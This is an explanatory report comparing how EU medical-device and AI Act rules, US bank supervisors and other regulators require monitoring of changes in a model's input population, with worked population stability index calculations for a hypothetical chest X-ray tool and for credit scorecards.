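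If successive reports each gave the mix of exams, a reader could still compare them to find a change that neither describes, but only if the manufacturer used the same categories each time. In December 2022 the Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities work together, published guidance on these reports with a template. The guidance is not binding, so it makes consistent reporting easier but doesn't guarantee it.

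Manufacturers must update the report at least every two years for devices in risk class IIa, and at least every year for classes IIb and III. Software that supports diagnosis is generally in class IIa or higher. For class III and implantable devices, manufacturers submit the report for evaluation to a *notified body*, an organization designated to assess products before sale. For other devices, they make it available to the notified body and, on request, to authorities. If the X-ray tool is in class IIa or IIb, the authority responsible for it may never see the report without requesting it.

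In December 2025 the Commission proposed making safety reports less frequent and moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, which lists products to which few of the Act's articles apply directly. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B in July 2026 but left medical devices in Section A. The Commission must now add requirements reflecting Article 72 to the separate machinery law. If lawmakers moved medical devices in the same way, a monitoring duty could survive in medical device law too, but its content would depend on how they rewrote it.

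As long as devices stay in Section A, a manufacturer can build the AI Act's monitoring into its existing plan for the device, provided that this gives equivalent protection. For the X-ray tool, a combined plan could track the mix of exams and the tool's accuracy on each part of that mix. The manufacturer could then include the results in its regular medical device report.

### What an authority could require for the X-ray tool

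As of December 2026, an authority would rely mainly on the Medical Device Regulation. It could request the latest safety report, the surveillance plan behind it, and the documents that show the tool meets the Regulation's requirements. From August 2028, if the tool is newly on the market or significantly redesigned, the authority could also make requests under the AI Act. The same national authority would usually handle both, because the European Commission's *Article 74* makes the body that already supervises Annex I products responsible for them under the Act. Financial supervisors do the same for banks' systems.

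| Request | Basis | What the authority would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Latest safety report | Medical Device Regulation, Article 86 | An estimate of the patient population, with the mix of exams if the manufacturer included it |
| Approval test set | AI Act, Article 74 | The exams themselves, from which it could count the 50%, 30% and 20% |
| Monitoring plan | AI Act, Article 72 and Annex IV | Whether the provider intended to count exams by source |
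| Monitoring results | AI Act, Articles 21 and 72 | The current 30%, 45% and 25%, if the provider counted them |
| Logs | AI Act, Articles 21 and 26 | Recent use, possibly for only six months and without the source of each exam |

The authority has much better access to data on the old population than on the new one. Article 74 gives it full access to the documentation and development data sets where relevant and necessary for its work, but does not give it the same access to hospital data. For that, the authority would depend on Article 21, which the Omnibus left unchanged. Under that article, a provider that receives a reasoned request must supply the information needed to show that the system meets the technical requirements, and any logs under its control.

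The authority would have to connect its questions to one of those requirements, so it could not demand a general description of the hospital's patients. But it could point out that emergency and inpatient exams made up 50% of the approval data, ask what share they make up now, and request evidence that the tool is still accurate on them. The provider would find it hard to answer without giving the new share, 70%, or at least separate accuracy figures for these patients. If the provider had never collected either, the authority could question whether the provider's monitoring was good enough to evaluate compliance.

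An explanation for the change would be harder to obtain. Suppose the outpatient share fell because the hospital opened a clinic that does not use the tool. The provider may not know this, and none of the articles requires it to find out why a population changed. The hospital knows and must cooperate with the authority, but someone has to think to ask it.

### Guidance instead of a binding template

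The Omnibus's recitals give two reasons for dropping the binding template. Lawmakers wanted uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and they wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organizations. The same recital removes the Commission's power to approve codes of practice through binding acts, including the code for general-purpose models.

The case for flexibility has some merit. A hospital tool and a system that ranks job applicants receive different inputs, and their true outcomes become known at different speeds. A single form might be too vague for both, or might fit one and create pointless paperwork for the other. The Commission can also revise guidance more easily than a binding act, which is useful while monitoring methods are still changing. And a template for a monitoring plan would not have required providers to send any findings to an authority.

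However, the original Act called for a list of required elements as well as a form, and a short list could have suited very different systems. For example, a requirement to name the reference population and the inputs that will be compared with it works for both X-rays and job applications. With a binding list, an authority could have compared the plans of two competing X-ray tools item by item, and a provider that left out the population would have had to defend the omission. With a voluntary template, the provider can choose another format. National authorities may also come to expect different things, and the recitals call for timely guidance to avoid such "divergent interpretation and uneven application". On balance, the loss of comparability for authorities probably outweighs the effort saved by providers, who must write a plan either way.

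The amended text leaves unclear whether the template is voluntary for medical devices. Article 72's paragraph on combining monitoring plans still refers to providers integrating the necessary elements "using the template", so a manufacturer that wants to combine its two plans might have to use a template that is optional for other providers. The Commission could resolve this in the guidance. Its original Omnibus proposal, available from the parliamentary database IPEX, listed guidelines on post-market monitoring among the documents in preparation.

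Technical standards could add detail. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly so that firms would have standards to work from before the rules applied. The Commission asked the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC to cover post-market monitoring in a standard on quality management, and a draft, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025. Standards of this type mainly govern procedures, such as who is responsible for monitoring and how a firm records and follows up its results. A provider could have all these procedures in place without having decided whether to count emergency exams.

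## What bank supervisors ask for, and how the three sets of rules compare

In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise how banks use models for lending, pricing, fraud detection and other purposes. On April 17, 2026, they replaced their main guidance on models, a 2011 text the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The same day, the OCC withdrew an older bulletin, *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), in which it had asked banks for something close to a full description of how their applicants had changed.

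### Monitoring under SR 26-2

The agencies define ongoing monitoring as evaluating how well a model meets expectations when circumstances may have changed. They list changes in "products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance, or market conditions". Of these, clients and data relevance are closest to the input population. If a card issuer began advertising to students, for example, its applicant pool would become younger and have shorter credit histories. A bank following the guidance would check whether its scoring model still predicted default as well as expected, but it would not have to state how the applicants had changed.

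The bank may wait a long time for the answer, because borrowers take time to default. In its 1997 bulletin, the OCC noted that the quality of new borrowers normally does not become apparent for up to 18 to 24 months. A bank that looked only at performance could lend to a changed population for that long before noticing a problem, although it could have counted the new applicants within weeks.

Banks decide most of the details. How often they write monitoring reports, and what those reports cover, depends on the type of model, the availability of new data and the model's *materiality*, which combines the size of its effect on the business with the importance of its purpose. A bank may do little more with a model it considers immaterial than keep it on a list and monitor its performance and any conditions that would make it matter more.

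The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or whose business is unusual for its size. The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model by adding the word "complex" before "quantitative method", which the 2011 definition did not do. A statistical credit scorecard would probably still qualify, but a bank could argue that a very simple one does not.

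### What the agencies dropped from SR 11-7

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the revision as a shift toward a more flexible, principles-based approach. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), an examiners' handbook that the agency also withdrew in April 2026, quotes SR 11-7 at length, so the two monitoring texts are easy to compare.

In 2011 the agencies listed nearly the same changes, without "data relevance", but they told banks to evaluate whether those changes required them to adjust, redevelop or replace the model. A bank therefore had to find out which changes had occurred. Under SR 26-2, it can start with the model's performance and stop there if the results look normal.

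SR 11-7 was also more specific about inputs:

- If a model worked well only for certain ranges of input values, the bank was to watch for cases approaching or exceeding those limits. A similar rule for the X-ray tool might have the manufacturer track the share of images from portable machines, if the tool was reliable only on images from fixed ones.
- The bank was to verify that incoming data remained accurate, complete and consistent with the model's purpose and design.
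- In validating a model, the bank was to check that the development data were reasonably representative of its portfolio or of market conditions. The agencies considered this especially important for outside data and new products.
- The bank was to analyze *overrides*, the cases in which staff set aside the model's output, and the reasons for them. Loan officers who meet unfamiliar applicants may notice a change before the statistics show it.

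The validation and monitoring sections of SR 26-2 contain none of these four instructions. The agencies still mention data quality and relevance as something to assess when testing a model, and still want banks to understand a model's limitations.

The loss is limited, because even SR 11-7 did not require a bank to name a reference population or report how far its customers had moved from it. The handbook lists 14 items that monitoring generally includes, and none is a breakdown of who the customers are.

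### What happens if a bank ignores the guidance

According to SR 26-2, the guidance contains no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) differs slightly, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. A footnote in the shared text supports the FDIC's version. The agencies can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

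An examiner therefore cannot criticize a bank just because it has no report on changes in its applicants. The examiner would need to connect the missing report to a more serious problem, such as a large volume of risky loans that the bank approved because nobody had noticed the change. By then, a report would be of little use as a warning.

This is part of a wider dispute about bank supervision. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for supervisory criticism, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks.

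### The models that SR 26-2 leaves out

SR 26-2 applies to traditional statistical models and to most machine learning, such as a neural network that predicts default. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The agencies consider both too new and fast-changing for this guidance. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), promised that the agencies would issue a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future". By early December 2026 there was no clear sign that they had issued it.

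The OCC has since given its examiners a separate framework for these systems (OCC, 2026). The framework, published in November, uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order from earlier in the autumn. As summarized in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank's data governance "may" address how representative its data are, and its monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. The law firm notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks.

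In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that regulators had nonetheless begun to ask about AI during routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). In September, the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that state examiners may use. Most US banks have far less than $30 billion in assets, so these questions may affect them more than SR 26-2 does.

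### The older scorecard reports

The 1997 bulletin dealt with credit scorecards, which give an applicant points for each piece of information, such as time in the current job, and add them up. The bank usually approves applicants above a cutoff score. The OCC wrote that banks "must produce reports" to monitor whether their scorecards remained accurate and reliable. An OCC bulletin is not a law, but examiners reviewed these reports when they visited.

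The OCC divided the reports into two groups. *Front-end* reports measure changes in the population when customers apply, before anyone knows who will repay. *Back-end* reports measure how the loans turned out and how well the scorecard had predicted it. The agency presented the front-end reports as an early warning.

There are two main front-end reports. A *population stability* report compares the current distribution of scores with the expected one. Lenders often condense it into the population stability index (PSI). A *characteristic analysis* tracks applicants' individual characteristics, such as income or debt, and how they affect scores. A bank needs both because changes in two characteristics can cancel out. If applicants have more debt but have also been in their jobs longer, the distribution of scores could stay the same even though the people applying are quite different.

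OCC (2006), a set of slides from a workshop on validating credit models, contains a worked example of characteristic analysis. The characteristic is the share of income that a borrower spends on debt payments. The reference population is the *development sample*, the borrowers whose records the bank used to build the scorecard.

| Debt payments as a share of income | Development sample | Recent borrowers | Points | Effect on average score |
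|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 25.40% | 7.30% | 83 | −15.02 |
| 5–6% | 20.80% | 11.10% | 73 | −7.08 |
| 6–10% | 26.90% | 21.10% | 65 | −3.77 |
| 10–12% | 14.70% | 22.90% | 55 | +4.51 |
| 12–20% | 10.20% | 28.10% | 51 | +9.13 |
| Over 20% | 1.96% | 5.90% | 48 | +1.89 |
| Missing | 0.04% | 3.60% | 65 | +2.31 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **100%** | | **−8.03** |

Each figure in the last column is the change in a group's share multiplied by its points. For example, the share of borrowers in the top row fell by 18.1 percentage points, and 0.181 × 83 is about 15. Altogether the average score fell by 8 points because borrowers now spend more of their income on debt.

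The slides then convert the points into risk. Suppose the scorecard's odds double with every 20 points, and the average borrower started with odds of 20 to 1, meaning 20 borrowers who repay for each one who does not. After an 8-point drop the odds are

20 × 2^(−8/20) ≈ 15.2 to 1

The share of bad loans therefore rises from 1/21, or 4.8%, to 1/16.2, or 6.2%. (The slides give slightly higher figures, 5% and almost 6.4%.) This forecast assumes pure covariate shift, meaning that a given score still implies the same risk as before. It also treats all borrowers as if they had lost 8 points, when some groups grew and others shrank.

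The row for missing values deserves as much attention as the rest. The share of borrowers with no figure for debt rose from 0.04% to 3.6%. The cause could be a new application form or a fault in the data feed, with no change in the borrowers. The scorecard gives a missing value 65 points, the same as a fairly low level of debt, so a bank could be overrating these borrowers without knowing it.

The manufacturer of the X-ray tool could make the same kind of table, with a row each for outpatient, emergency and inpatient exams. Instead of points, each row would use the average probability of disease that the tool assigned to those exams in the approval data. The total would show how much the new mix of exams should have moved the tool's average output. If the actual output had moved much further, the manufacturer would know that something else had changed as well.

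### Finding the cause of a shift

The OCC recommended that banks keep a *portfolio chronology log*, a record of events relevant to lending, to help them explain shifts. If a bank had started a marketing campaign in March, an analyst who saw the applicants change in April could find a likely explanation in the log. Many banks did not keep one. Keeping a log takes little work, and a hospital could do it too, with entries for each new scanner, software update or clinic opening.

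Even with a log, the cause of a change might remain uncertain. The OCC listed the economy, competitors, consumer behavior and the bank's own strategy as common causes. It warned that small changes could also be random or seasonal, and that banks would struggle to tell these from lasting ones before the loans had matured.

The bulletin describes a problem that a back-end report on the scorecard could have missed. A bank mails credit offers to people within a certain range of scores and forecasts its losses for the whole group. Borrowers at each score repay about as well as the scorecard predicted. But total losses far exceed the forecast, because people with the weakest scores in the range accepted the offer much more often than expected and those with the best scores accepted it less often. A count of acceptances by score would have revealed this long before the first default.

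In another example, the scorecard still ranks borrowers correctly while losses grow. A score of 200 corresponds to 60 good accounts for each bad one in the development sample, but only 30 in the current population, so the share of bad accounts rises from 1.6% to 3.2%. If the odds worsen in the same proportion at every score, people with higher scores remain safer than people with lower ones to the same degree. The OCC says model developers often call such a scorecard valid. But a bank told only that the scorecard was valid would not learn that its losses at that score had roughly doubled.

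The bulletin lists four ways a bank can respond to a shift: change the cutoff score, lend only to groups it expects to do better, replace the scorecard, or do nothing. A new scorecard may take 12 to 24 months to develop and validate. Doing nothing makes sense if the shift is small and temporary, but the bank should be reasonably certain that it is temporary, because otherwise it will keep making worse loans.

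The OCC also tied the timing of reports to loan volume. Large lenders were to report quarterly, if not monthly. Smaller ones might need 6 to 12 months or longer to make enough loans for a valid statistical analysis, just as the small clinic needs months to collect enough X-rays.

### How much of the old practice survives

Banks can still produce all these reports, and many probably will, because they lose money when their scorecards fail. But when the OCC withdrew the bulletin, examiners lost an official list they could compare with a bank's files.

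The FDIC still has a similar text, *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its credit card examination manual with pages dated March 2007. The agency's April 2026 notice lists two letters as rescinded and does not mention the manual. The chapter describes the PSI as a comparison with the development sample, which makes the reference population clear. It also says the index measures the erosion of a model's predictive power, which overstates what the PSI can show, because the index contains no information about who defaulted.

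According to the manual, examiners review selected parts of a bank's own validation work rather than validating models themselves. They generally do not need to know the details of every statistical test, but they should expect managers to be able to explain the tools they use. An examiner is therefore more likely to ask what a bank did about a high PSI than to recalculate it.

### Stricter rules in Europe, the UK and Canada

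Some supervisors outside the United States prescribe more, particularly for the models that banks use to calculate their required capital. Article 174 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation is binding and requires the data used to develop such a model to be representative of the bank's actual borrowers or exposures.

Under the European Banking Authority's 2017 guidelines on estimating default risk, banks check the match by comparing the scope of the model, the definition of default, the distribution of relevant risk characteristics and the lending standards in force when the data arose. Comparing risk characteristics shows which inputs moved, and comparing lending standards may help to explain why, since a bank that tightens its standards changes who gets a loan.

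The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, also collects validation results. Under instructions it issued in 2019, banks with approved internal models for credit risk submit these every year in a standard template. The results include how well a model separates good borrowers from bad ones compared with its earlier performance, how closely defaults match predictions, and how customers moved between rating grades. Because these banks all report the same figures, the supervisor can compare them, which the FDA and US bank examiners cannot easily do with firms' own reports. But the figures mainly concern the model's outputs. A reader could see that many borrowers had moved to a worse grade but not that they had taken on more debt.

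The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements. Its wording on monitoring closely follows SR 11-7, which US agencies have abandoned. The authority expects banks to assess whether changes in products, clients or markets call for changes to a model. It also expects the data for a model to represent the relevant portfolio or customers, and a named senior manager to be accountable for managing model risk.

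Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It takes effect on May 1, 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning, and institutions are to monitor their models in proportion to the risk. Neither the UK statement nor the Canadian guideline has a standard form for describing a change in customers, so banks decide more for themselves than they do under the European template.

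### The three sets of rules side by side

The table compares the FDA's rules, the EU's rules for a medical tool and US bank guidance on the five questions a description should answer. The EU column combines the AI Act with the Medical Device Regulation because the X-ray tool would fall under both.

| | FDA | EU | US bank supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs moved? | Asks for the make-up of new data sets in a change plan, but not for what changed in use | AI Act: no explicit question. Device report: must estimate the size and characteristics of the population using the device | Mention clients and data relevance as possible changes. Until April 2026, the OCC listed characteristic analysis as an example report |
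| How far? | Asks how similar each data set is to the intended use population | No comparison with the approval data required | No measure specified. The 1997 bulletin compared actual with expected scores |
| In which segments? | Asks how the manufacturer will find changes in performance in patient subpopulations | Instructions for use give performance for specific groups "when appropriate" | No specific request |
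| Why? | Draft guidance of January 2025 includes a search for causes in the monitoring plan | No duty to find the cause | No specific request. The 1997 bulletin recommended a log of events |
| With what effect? | Asks for performance tests of each new version and whether there is a plan to monitor use | Provider must evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements, including accuracy | The main subject of monitoring |
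| Who reads the answer? | Reviewers read the plan. Findings mostly stay in the manufacturer's files | Provider keeps the plan and results, and authorities can request them. A notified body has access to the device report | Bank managers, and examiners who ask for it |
| How often? | Plan: once, before sale. Periodic reports for PMA devices: usually yearly | AI Act: no fixed interval. Device report: at least every one or two years, depending on risk class | The bank decides, according to the model and its risk |
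| What follows if it is missing? | Reviewers may object to a weak plan. Breaking an authorized plan can make the device adulterated and misbranded | Having no monitoring plan breaches Article 72 once it applies. A plan that omits the patient mix may still comply | No criticism for that alone. Action is possible over unsafe practices or violations of law |

The three sets of rules are most alike in how they treat the effect of a change, and all three let a firm say little about its cause. A regulator could therefore learn that the X-ray tool's accuracy had fallen without learning why.

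The threat of punishment is greatest at the FDA, but it applies to whatever the manufacturer wrote in its own plan. Bank supervisors' guidance requires almost nothing in writing, but their examiners visit regularly and can ask to see a bank's records. An examiner who knows what a characteristic analysis is can request one, and a bank with a well-run scorecard will probably have it on file. The FDA and EU authorities have less routine contact with firms, so they depend more on what the rules tell a manufacturer to write down in advance.

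## Reporting which inputs moved and how far

The rules leave the X-ray tool's manufacturer to decide how to measure a change in the tool's exams. The manufacturer first has to choose what to compare the current exams with. Depending on that choice, the measured fall in the share of outpatients can be 20 percentage points or almost nothing.

### Choosing the reference population

The manufacturer has four main candidates.

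| Reference population | What a difference from it means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some kinds of exam are more or less common than in the data the model learned from | Manufacturers often add extra rare cases, so the mix may never have matched real patients |
| Approval test data | The published accuracy figures come from a different mix of exams | Some hospitals differ from it from the first day |
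| First months of use | A hospital's own patients have changed since it installed the tool | The first months may be unusual, for example if they fall in winter |
| Previous month or quarter | Something changed recently | Slow changes stay hidden |

The main reference should usually be the approval test data, because the regulator relied on the accuracy that the manufacturer measured on those data. A comparison with the training data can be misleading. For example, if the training set was deliberately made up of half emergency exams, the current share of 45% would look like a fall, although it has risen from 30% in the approval data.

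A baseline from the first months of use shows whether a hospital's own patients have changed. At hospitals like those in Mississauga, a comparison with the approval data alone could not separate later drift from the gap that existed at the start. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) supports monitoring each site separately. In a simulated network of breast imaging centers, all the site-by-site schemes detected drift better than a single monitor on the pooled outputs, improving the F1 score by 1.4% to 10.3%. The F1 score penalizes both missed changes and false alarms.

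Comparing each period with the one before is convenient because the manufacturer always has recent data. *Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection* (2022) lists these sliding references alongside stationary ones, which never change, and growing ones, which add each new batch of data. Suppose the outpatient share falls evenly from 50% to 30% over twelve months. Each month's share is only about 1.7 points below the last, so with a sliding monthly reference the measured change would never reach the ten-point trigger in the manufacturer's plan. A growing reference would understate the change. By the twelfth month, the outpatient share in the reference would be about 41%, so the fall would appear to be 11 points instead of 20.

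Sliding references are better than fixed ones at dating sudden events. To find the effect of COVID-19, Kore and colleagues compared samples of 500 images from two 30-day windows, set 30 days apart, and moved both windows forward through time. Their monitor raised an alarm when the first wave arrived and another when it ended. The second alarm correctly flagged another change in the images, but a reader who saw only that alarm could not tell whether the hospitals were moving away from their usual patients or back toward them. A comparison with a fixed sample from 2019 would have shown the direction.

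Seasons also complicate the comparison, since more people have pneumonia in winter. The manufacturer can compare each January with the previous January. Similarly, *Probability of default pros and cons of the population stability index*, an article from the risk managers' association GARP, gives the example of comparing a loan portfolio with the same portfolio one year earlier. This removes the effect of the season but can miss slow drift, because a steady fall of five points a year would look equally small in each comparison.

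A useful report would compare the latest exams with the approval data to show how far the mix has moved, and give monthly shares to show when it moved. If the manufacturer retrains the tool and adopts a new test set, it should keep the old comparison alongside the new one. Otherwise the reported change drops to almost nothing when the test set changes.

### Choosing variables and segments in advance

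*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a discussion of AI in British radiology, says such tools can degrade when patient demographics, imaging hardware, diagnostic criteria or reporting standards change. Counting inputs can reveal only the first two changes. For the X-ray tool, the manufacturer could track age, sex, the source of the exam, the hospital, the scanner model, whether the machine was portable, and the main image settings.

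The manufacturer should fix the list of variables it will test before seeing the data. If it tested 20 unrelated variables at the usual 5% level and none had changed, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Statistical corrections can reduce that chance, but only if the analyst counts every test, including those that showed no change. Fixing the list in advance also obliges the manufacturer to report the variables that stayed the same, which helps a regulator rule out explanations.

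Some variables only create noise. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested drift monitors on a 137.5-million-row table from the online retailer Trendyol. One monitor that checked each column separately raised an alarm at every point in the data, even where the researchers had introduced no change. They traced the failure to columns that behaved like ID numbers. A hospital's exam numbers would cause the same problem, because this year's numbers are all higher than last year's.

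A variable can also change when the people it describes do not. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a scorecard that counts recent credit enquiries. When a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's records for a marketing campaign, every potential customer gains an enquiry and seems riskier. In a hospital, the share of emergency visits could jump because administrators began recording urgent outpatient visits as emergencies. The manufacturer should therefore state how it defines each segment and whether the definition has changed.

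The report should also say how much the model relies on each input that shifted. The Israeli health organization Clalit uses a model with 48 inputs to decide which chronic patients nurses should contact first. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in one of them in mid-2023, patients' latest result on a blood test for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. The same shift in a more influential input could have affected the model's scores. Without knowing the input's influence, a reader could not rank this change against changes in the other 47.

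The manufacturer has to balance detail against sample size when it divides inputs into segments. Three exam sources, ten hospitals, five scanner models and four age groups make 600 combinations, most with too few patients to draw conclusions from. The manufacturer could report each variable on its own, plus a few combinations it has reason to worry about, such as portable images of older patients.

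### Missing, out-of-range and rejected inputs

Some exams never enter a table of shares because the patient's age is missing, a hospital sent a child's X-ray to a tool meant for adults, or the tool rejected the image as too poor to read. Leaving these exams out can hide part of the change.

Suppose the tool rejects 2% of outpatient images and 20% of emergency and inpatient images, because more of the emergency and inpatient images come from portable machines. Out of every 1,000 exams, the hospital now sends 300 outpatient, 450 emergency and 250 inpatient. The tool accepts 294, 360 and 200 of them. The outpatient share is 34% among accepted exams but 30% among all exams sent, so counting only accepted exams makes the fall from 50% look smaller than it is. The hospital gets no answer from the tool for the 146 rejected exams, and 140 of those belong to emergency patients and inpatients, who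 are generally sicker.

The rules researchers use to exclude images, often for good reasons, would be risky in a monitoring report. Kore and colleagues kept 239,235 of 527,887 images. They removed non-frontal images, images with incomplete records, and all but the last frontal image from each study. They also kept only images from the ten most common imaging devices, which had produced about 98% of the images. The device rule has little effect on an experiment, but in a monitoring report it would exclude every image from a newly installed scanner until that scanner was among the ten most common.

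The report should give the number of exams received, processed and rejected, by source and by reason. Missing values can have their own row, as in the OCC's scorecard table. Software can help find inputs that do not belong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* adapted control charts, which factories use to spot faulty production, to X-ray images. In simulations of two months with 100 images a day, the method distinguished adult chest X-rays from children's and from other kinds of X-ray.

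### The population stability index

The PSI from lenders' scorecard reports is easy to calculate. For each segment, *e* is the share in the reference population (the "expected" share) and *a* is the actual share now. The index is

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

where ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up over all segments. For a continuous variable such as age, the analyst first divides the values into ranges, or bins.

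| Source of exam | Reference (e) | Current (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Emergency | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.15 | +0.405 | 0.061 |
| Inpatient | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 | +0.223 | 0.011 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | **0.174** |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no product is negative and a rise in one segment cannot cancel a fall in another. The products also show which segments account for the change. Here, outpatients contribute 59% of the total.

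By custom, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and 0.25 or more a significant one. The X-ray tool's 0.174 is therefore "moderate". A regulator who received only that word would not learn that outpatients' share of exams fell from half to less than a third. The PSI also doesn't show the direction of the change, since it would still be 0.174 if the two columns of shares were swapped.

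Without the rejected exams in the earlier example, the PSI would be 0.105. If the manufacturer compared each month only with the one before, the PSI would stay near 0.001 all year.

### Where the cut-offs come from

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index's name and cut-offs to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. Lewis used 0.10 and 0.25 in an example. A value below 0.10 needed no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 called for further investigation, and one above 0.25 might require a new model. He did not connect the cut-offs to any particular size of shift or to the number of borrowers.

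According to *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018), a high PSI can lead a bank to investigate internally or the Federal Reserve to audit it, although nobody set the cut-offs with false alarms or missed changes in mind. The cut-offs also vary between fields. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of quality measures for medical data, calls a change significant above 0.2, so a PSI of 0.22 would be significant in a hospital but moderate in a bank.

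### How chance affects the PSI

Two samples from the same population never have exactly the same shares, so the PSI is above zero even when nothing has changed. With *B* bins and samples of *N* and *M* cases, its expected value is roughly

(B − 1) × (1/N + 1/M)

With ten bins and two samples of 200, the population stability index (PSI) expected from chance alone is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, just below the first cut-off. Building on work by Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo, Ba (2026) gives the full distribution of these chance values in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*. It is (1/N + 1/M) times a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where N and M are the sample sizes and B is the number of bins. For the same two samples, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.169 one time in twenty. With two samples of 1,000, that threshold falls to 0.034, so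 a PSI of 0.1 could be noise at a small clinic but clear evidence of change at a large hospital.

The X-ray tool's PSI of 0.174 would pass the one-in-twenty test with as few as 70 exams in each period, because it is calculated over only three segments. With 200 exams in each period, the expected PSI without any change would be 0.02.

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) shows that a firm that ignores sample size can get false alarms every day. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public data set about income, with 14 variables, ten bins for the PSI and an alarm threshold of 0.2. Each day's batch came from the reference data, so every alarm was false. With 50 cases a day, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 cases it raised one on about 12 days, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 300 on none. The PSI formula explains most of this pattern. With 50 cases and a very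 large reference, the expected PSI is about 9/50 = 0.18 for each variable, and with 14 variables at least one is likely to exceed 0.2.

In *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, du Pisanie and Visagie (2020) ran a million simulations with no real change at each of several sample sizes, from 1,000 cases to a million. The PSI never reached 0.1. They reasonably conclude that the index has little merit as a statistical test. Their result also means that chance can hardly explain a PSI above 0.1 when a firm has thousands of cases, but it remains doubtful whether 0.1 is the right size of change to worry about.

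Potgieter and colleagues illustrate both problems with ten equal categories. With 50 borrowers and no change in the population, the calculated PSI exceeded 0.25 in 24% of simulations, and a bank might replace its model at that level. With 500 borrowers and a true PSI of 0.1, the calculated PSI exceeded 0.25 in 0.03% of simulations. They count the second result as a failure to detect a moderate shift. This seems harsh, because Lewis's rule calls for an investigation at 0.1, not a new model.

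The simplest remedy is to report the sample sizes and the number of bins next to every PSI, so that a reader can work out how much of it chance could explain. The manufacturer can also base its alarm threshold on an acceptable false-alarm rate. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing method for clinical risk models, recommends no default threshold for its drift monitor. At one setting, the monitor caught 40 of 48 artificial shifts but also raised 27 false alarms. It argues that a principled choice of threshold needs a target false-alarm rate set in advance and calibrated on the population where the system is in use.

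### Bins, empty segments and tolerances

The PSI depends heavily on how the analyst groups the data. In an example by du Pisanie and Visagie, a scorecard has ten groups that each originally held 10% of borrowers. Later the groups hold 5%, 15%, 5%, 15% and so on, which gives a PSI of 0.275, a "significant" change. If the analyst merges neighboring groups in pairs, each of the five new groups holds 20% both before and after, and the PSI is exactly 0.

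The same can happen to the X-ray tool. If its manufacturer had combined outpatient and emergency exams into one segment for patients from outside the hospital, that segment would have fallen from 80% to 75%, and the PSI would have been 0.014 instead of 0.174. The manufacturer should therefore fix the segments beforehand, because the result depends on them and choosing them later would invite manipulation.

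If a hospital installs a scanner model that was absent from the approval data, *e* is zero for that segment and the PSI is infinite. Analysts avoid this by dropping the segment, merging it with another, or replacing the zero with a small number. Suppose the new scanner now produces 5% of images. Replacing the zero with 0.1% adds 0.19 to the PSI, while replacing it with 0.01% adds 0.31, so an arbitrary choice decides whether the change is classed as moderate or significant. Ba recommends another index, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite when a segment is empty. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that it is also less sensitive to shifts. In a report to a regulator, a sentence that names the new scanner and gives its share of images would be more informative than either index.

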